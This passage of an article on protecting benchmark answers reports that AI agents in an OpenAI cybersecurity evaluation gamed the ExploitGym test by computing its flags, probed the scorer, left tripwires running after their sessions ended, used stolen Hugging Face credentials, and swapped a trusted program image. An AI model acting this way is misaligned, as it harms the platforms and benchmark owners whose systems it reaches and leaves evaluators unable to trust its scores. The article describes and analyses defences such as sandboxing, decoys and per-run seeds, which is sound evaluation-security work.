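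OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack on 25 July, along with models derived from it. This safety measure also makes the test material less likely to reach a product through those models. The agent that read the ten rows, however, was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Those rows will affect later models only if OpenAI trains on the agent's transcript.

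### Flags that anyone could calculate

The agents already had a way to get the answers without Hugging Face. Each ExploitGym answer is a flag, which the test software generates by feeding some details of the task and a value called a seed into a keyed hash, a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore calculate every flag. The agents worked out ExploitGym's default seed from published material, and the flags in OpenAI's tests matched the ones that seed produces.

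An agent suggested this method within an hour of the main message board's first message, according to Wijk and colleagues. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its practice machine and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. OpenAI's setup didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the calculated flags. For comparison, the best model in the original ExploitGym paper solved 157 of the 898 tasks, about 17%, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

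The agents didn't know this. They had read the paper and expected a scorer to go through their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the assigned vulnerability. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would look for where it first appeared. Some warned newcomers not to look at theirs. Much like a careful examiner, they treated the flag as something a single reading could ruin.

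That belief explains the agents' interest in the scorer, which seems to have been the main motive for the attack. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. They also set up tripwires, small programs that sent information back to the message board after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running.

Scoring code can therefore be as sensitive as the answers. An agent that knows how to fool the scorer may get credit for every task, including those that nobody can solve, whereas one answer helps it with only one task. Angulo and colleagues treat the two problems separately because they need different remedies. Isolation can stop an agent from finding an answer, and transcript review can reveal that it found one, but a scorer that accepts faked work needs a better design.

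Test environments also need protection against changes. Starting on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted CyberGym program image in OpenAI's package store with its own version, so that its practice machine would load that version and the task would be easy. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it. If one had, the resulting score would have looked normal.

Hugging Face's summary says that neither the researchers behind ExploitGym nor their computers were involved in deploying or running OpenAI's test. According to Willison, the researchers' own setup blocked all outside connections except those needed to install software. OpenAI made a similar exception, and its agents got out through the package service. The agents used an application on Modal as a base. Dubach reports that an unknown third party had set up this application and labelled it CyberGym, and that it had an opening to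 the internet that the original CyberGym doesn't provide.

### Gates, encryption and marker strings

A gated download requires people to register or ask permission before they can get a file. Wang and colleagues recommend gated downloads, with terms that forbid sharing the questions. Gates should work well against search engines and web crawlers, which had picked up many of the answers in their study.

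They worked less well against the July agents. On 9 July an agent found a gated Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, and asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Wijk and colleagues think this request started the search that found the stolen credentials. Other agents applied for access to private datasets, and a few succeeded. An owner who approves requests by hand may have only a name and a short explanation to judge by, and an agent can write those as well as a person can.

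Encryption protects a file from anyone who doesn't have the key. But if a benchmark's author wants everyone to be able to run the test, the key has to be public too. The encryption then stops a crawler from collecting the answers by accident, but not an agent that can follow the instructions for decrypting them. (Agents decrypted OpenAI's stolen signing key on 19 July in much the same way.)

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence that an author puts in every file of a test. Developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, but a model that can't may still have learned the answers. A marker doesn't stop an agent from reading answers during a test, and searching for it won't find copies of the questions that leave it out.

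### Keeping the answers somewhere else

An author can also share only part of a test and show the rest to nobody. If a model does much better on the shared part, the answers to that part have probably leaked.

Epoch AI used this method after a 2025 dispute over OpenAI's authorized access to FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them.

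OpenAI had promised not to train on the FrontierMath material. In a reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI called that promise "a verbal agreement". Nothing in the dispute showed that OpenAI had broken it. But other developers were competing on a test whose answers OpenAI had, and they had no way to check whether it had kept its promise.

The 50 held-out problems made checking possible, though only for large leaks. Suppose a model can honestly solve 40% of the problems, and we compare its scores on 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move it, is:

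√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 250 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.076

That is 7.6 percentage points, so chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when the gap reaches about 15 points. The nine-point inflation in the earlier example would probably go unnoticed.

A held-out set also protects the answers better than the questions. Each test of a model that runs on its developer's computers sends the private questions to the developer, which may keep them in its logs. Under Epoch AI's plan, OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 problems anyway. A developer that wanted to cheat could pay mathematicians to solve them.

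Some authors keep the answers on a scoring server. The tester submits the model's answer, and the server returns only "right" or "wrong". An intruder on the testing firm's machine would find no answers there. But each result still reveals some information about the answer. If a question has four options and the server allows unlimited attempts, three wrong guesses reveal the answer. The server therefore has to limit attempts, and its owner has to guard it well because it holds the whole answer key.

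Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems has no answer key because nobody had solved the problems when they were chosen. Instead, a program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers and commits to granting it uniformly and never exclusively, which addresses the main objection raised in 2025. However, a single success can make a problem useless for further testing. This kind of test also provides little information about models that can't solve any of the problems.

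### Expiring keys, decoys and logs

Credentials that expire quickly give an intruder less time to reach private test files. By 13 July some of the agents had noticed that their tokens had expired or no longer worked, and one told the others not to bother with a Hugging Face token, though they still had whatever they had already downloaded.

A decoy credential opens nothing and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Decoys should work well against AI agents, which often test the credentials they find. If a decoy had been among the 14 users' credentials that an agent tested on the morning of 10 July, the alarm would have come about 19 hours before an agent first read the settings of a Hugging Face production server, though somebody would still have had to act on it. A decoy gives no warning if an agent reads it but never tries it, as happens in an access-only incident.

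A test's author can also put a few wrong answers in the answer file. A model that gives exactly those wrong answers has probably read the file.

Access logs can reduce how much test material an author has to discard after a break-in, though they don't prevent one. Suppose an intruder gets into an account holding 1,000 test questions that cost $500 each to write. If the logs show that the intruder opened only ten, replacing those costs $5,000. Without logs, the author has to choose between spending $500,000 on replacing all 1,000 and using a test it can no longer trust.

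Test authors can also plan to replace all their material. *Uncheatable Eval* measures how well models predict newly published text, and its maintainers keep adding more, so a model that has read last year's text gains little on this year's. This works because new text is plentiful and needs no answer key. Hacking tests are harder to replace because each task needs a real vulnerability and someone to build a practice machine around it.

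### What should each holder do?

A benchmark's author, a hosting platform, several testing firms and every developer that uses the benchmark may all hold copies of it. The table shows a reasonable way to divide the work of protecting the answers, based on the failures above, and what currently obliges each holder to do its share.

| Holder | What it should do | What obliges it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
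| Benchmark author | Check that tasks are solvable, make each tester choose a new seed, and record who has the answers | Mostly nothing, apart from promises to funders and contributors |
| Hosting platform | Restrict private files, log who opens them, and tell the account holder which ones an intruder reached | Its contract with the user, and data protection law if the files contain personal data |
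| Testing firm | Isolate the test, remove stray answers, monitor runs, and delete copies it no longer needs | Its contract with the developer |
| Developer | Keep test material out of training, tell its owner what an agent read, and report the exposure alongside the score | Licence or access terms, and its own policies |

Test holders can easily overlook answers left in the test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe coding tests that left the correct fix in the project's version history, and others that left solutions in a configuration file. An agent can find these without internet access, so sealing the sandbox doesn't protect them.

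The most detailed set of rules for testing firms in these cases comes from a developer. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to certain practices:

1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before each evaluation.
2. Allow one outside connection, to the model itself, and keep the keys for it outside the sandbox.
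3. Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
4. Confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle.
5. State what is in and out of scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet").
6. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of scope.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the firm decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

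No law requires these practices, but they probably influence testers more than ordinary advice would, because firms need Anthropic's consent to test its unreleased models. Anthropic says that it follows the practices too, and that outside testing has resumed with them in place. OpenAI has also called for better standards, after two outside testing partners found that its models had reached the public internet during tests.

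The fourth practice matters more than it might seem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard. Even so, removing the impossible ones would probably have protected Hugging Face's datasets more than restricting access to the datasets further.

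Anthropic's practices are meant to keep the model away from other people's systems. They protect test answers indirectly, because an agent that can't leave its sandbox can't fetch an answer key from an outside server. But they don't cover how a testing firm should store the answers, or whom it should tell if a model reads them.

### Who tells the benchmark's author?

The law may not require anyone to tell a test's author that its answers were read. Most breach notification laws protect personal data, and a file of hacking exercises normally contains none. In the EU, a platform might have to report the theft of a private test to a cybersecurity authority if the test counts as a trade secret, but that report wouldn't go to the author. Computer-crime laws can punish an intruder without requiring anyone to notify the author.

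Hugging Face promised in its July notice to contact affected parties directly "as required", but it may not be required to contact anyone about a file that no law covers. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would continue to notify the owners of services whose accounts its models had used. Neither promise ensures that a CyberGym author will be told, because the person whose account held the 731 MB file could be an author or a student who had permission to use a copy.

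So a warning may have to pass from the developer to the platform, then to the account holder, and then to the author, who has to tell everyone who publishes scores. If any of them doesn't pass it on, people will keep comparing models with a test that some models have read.

A duty to tell the author directly would require very little work from the developer, which usually has the transcript and can see which test the files came from. The developer would need to state which questions its agents had read, which models had read them, and whether it would keep the transcripts out of training. The author could then retire the affected questions or publish scores with and without them. If a private test's author is hard to identify, the developer could ask the platform to pass the message on.

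People who read the scores also need to know about any contamination. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each published score, on which the evaluator marks each of the five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, since an outsider can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. For acquired contamination, the evaluator has to record whether anyone monitored the sandbox's boundary, because a model that has escaped may also have altered its transcript.

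The form is voluntary, and current practice falls far short of it. None of the 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations that the researchers reviewed dealt with all five types. Of the 21 where a model could have acquired answers during the test, only one fully described how the evaluators had prevented or checked for this. These figures are approximate because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed, especially about whether acquired contamination was possible.

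### Should tests be secret at all?

When test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems now in the set are public. Outside mathematicians might have found many of the errors sooner if they had been able to read the rest, though published mathematics contains mistakes too. Anyone who relied on a FrontierMath score before June had little chance of discovering these errors on their own.

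ExploitGym is at the other extreme. It is on GitHub, so anyone can run it and examine the tasks. That openness makes it easier to discover that some tasks are impossible, but it also gave the agents what they needed to calculate the flags.

Test authors can keep most of their questions private and still allow some outside checking. They can publish a sample, let a few outside experts inspect the rest in confidence, and release old questions once they have replaced them. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private questions when the test launches. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the questions, but it lets anyone confirm, once they are released, that they haven't changed. These measures don't help a researcher who wants to rerun the whole test while some of its questions are still private.

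Secrecy is a poor main defence for scoring code. The code has to run wherever the test runs, so many people will have copies, and an agent can learn about it by watching which answers get credit. Secrecy helps somewhat more when the scorer uses a language model to judge transcripts, because an agent that knows the model's exact instructions can write text designed to fool it, but hiding the instructions only delays this.

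It is better to make the secret small and easy to change. ExploitGym's code and paper could have stayed public if OpenAI had picked a new random seed for each run and kept it out of the agents' reach. The agents would have known how the flags were made but couldn't have calculated one without the seed. If a seed did leak, replacing it would take seconds and give all 898 tasks new answers.
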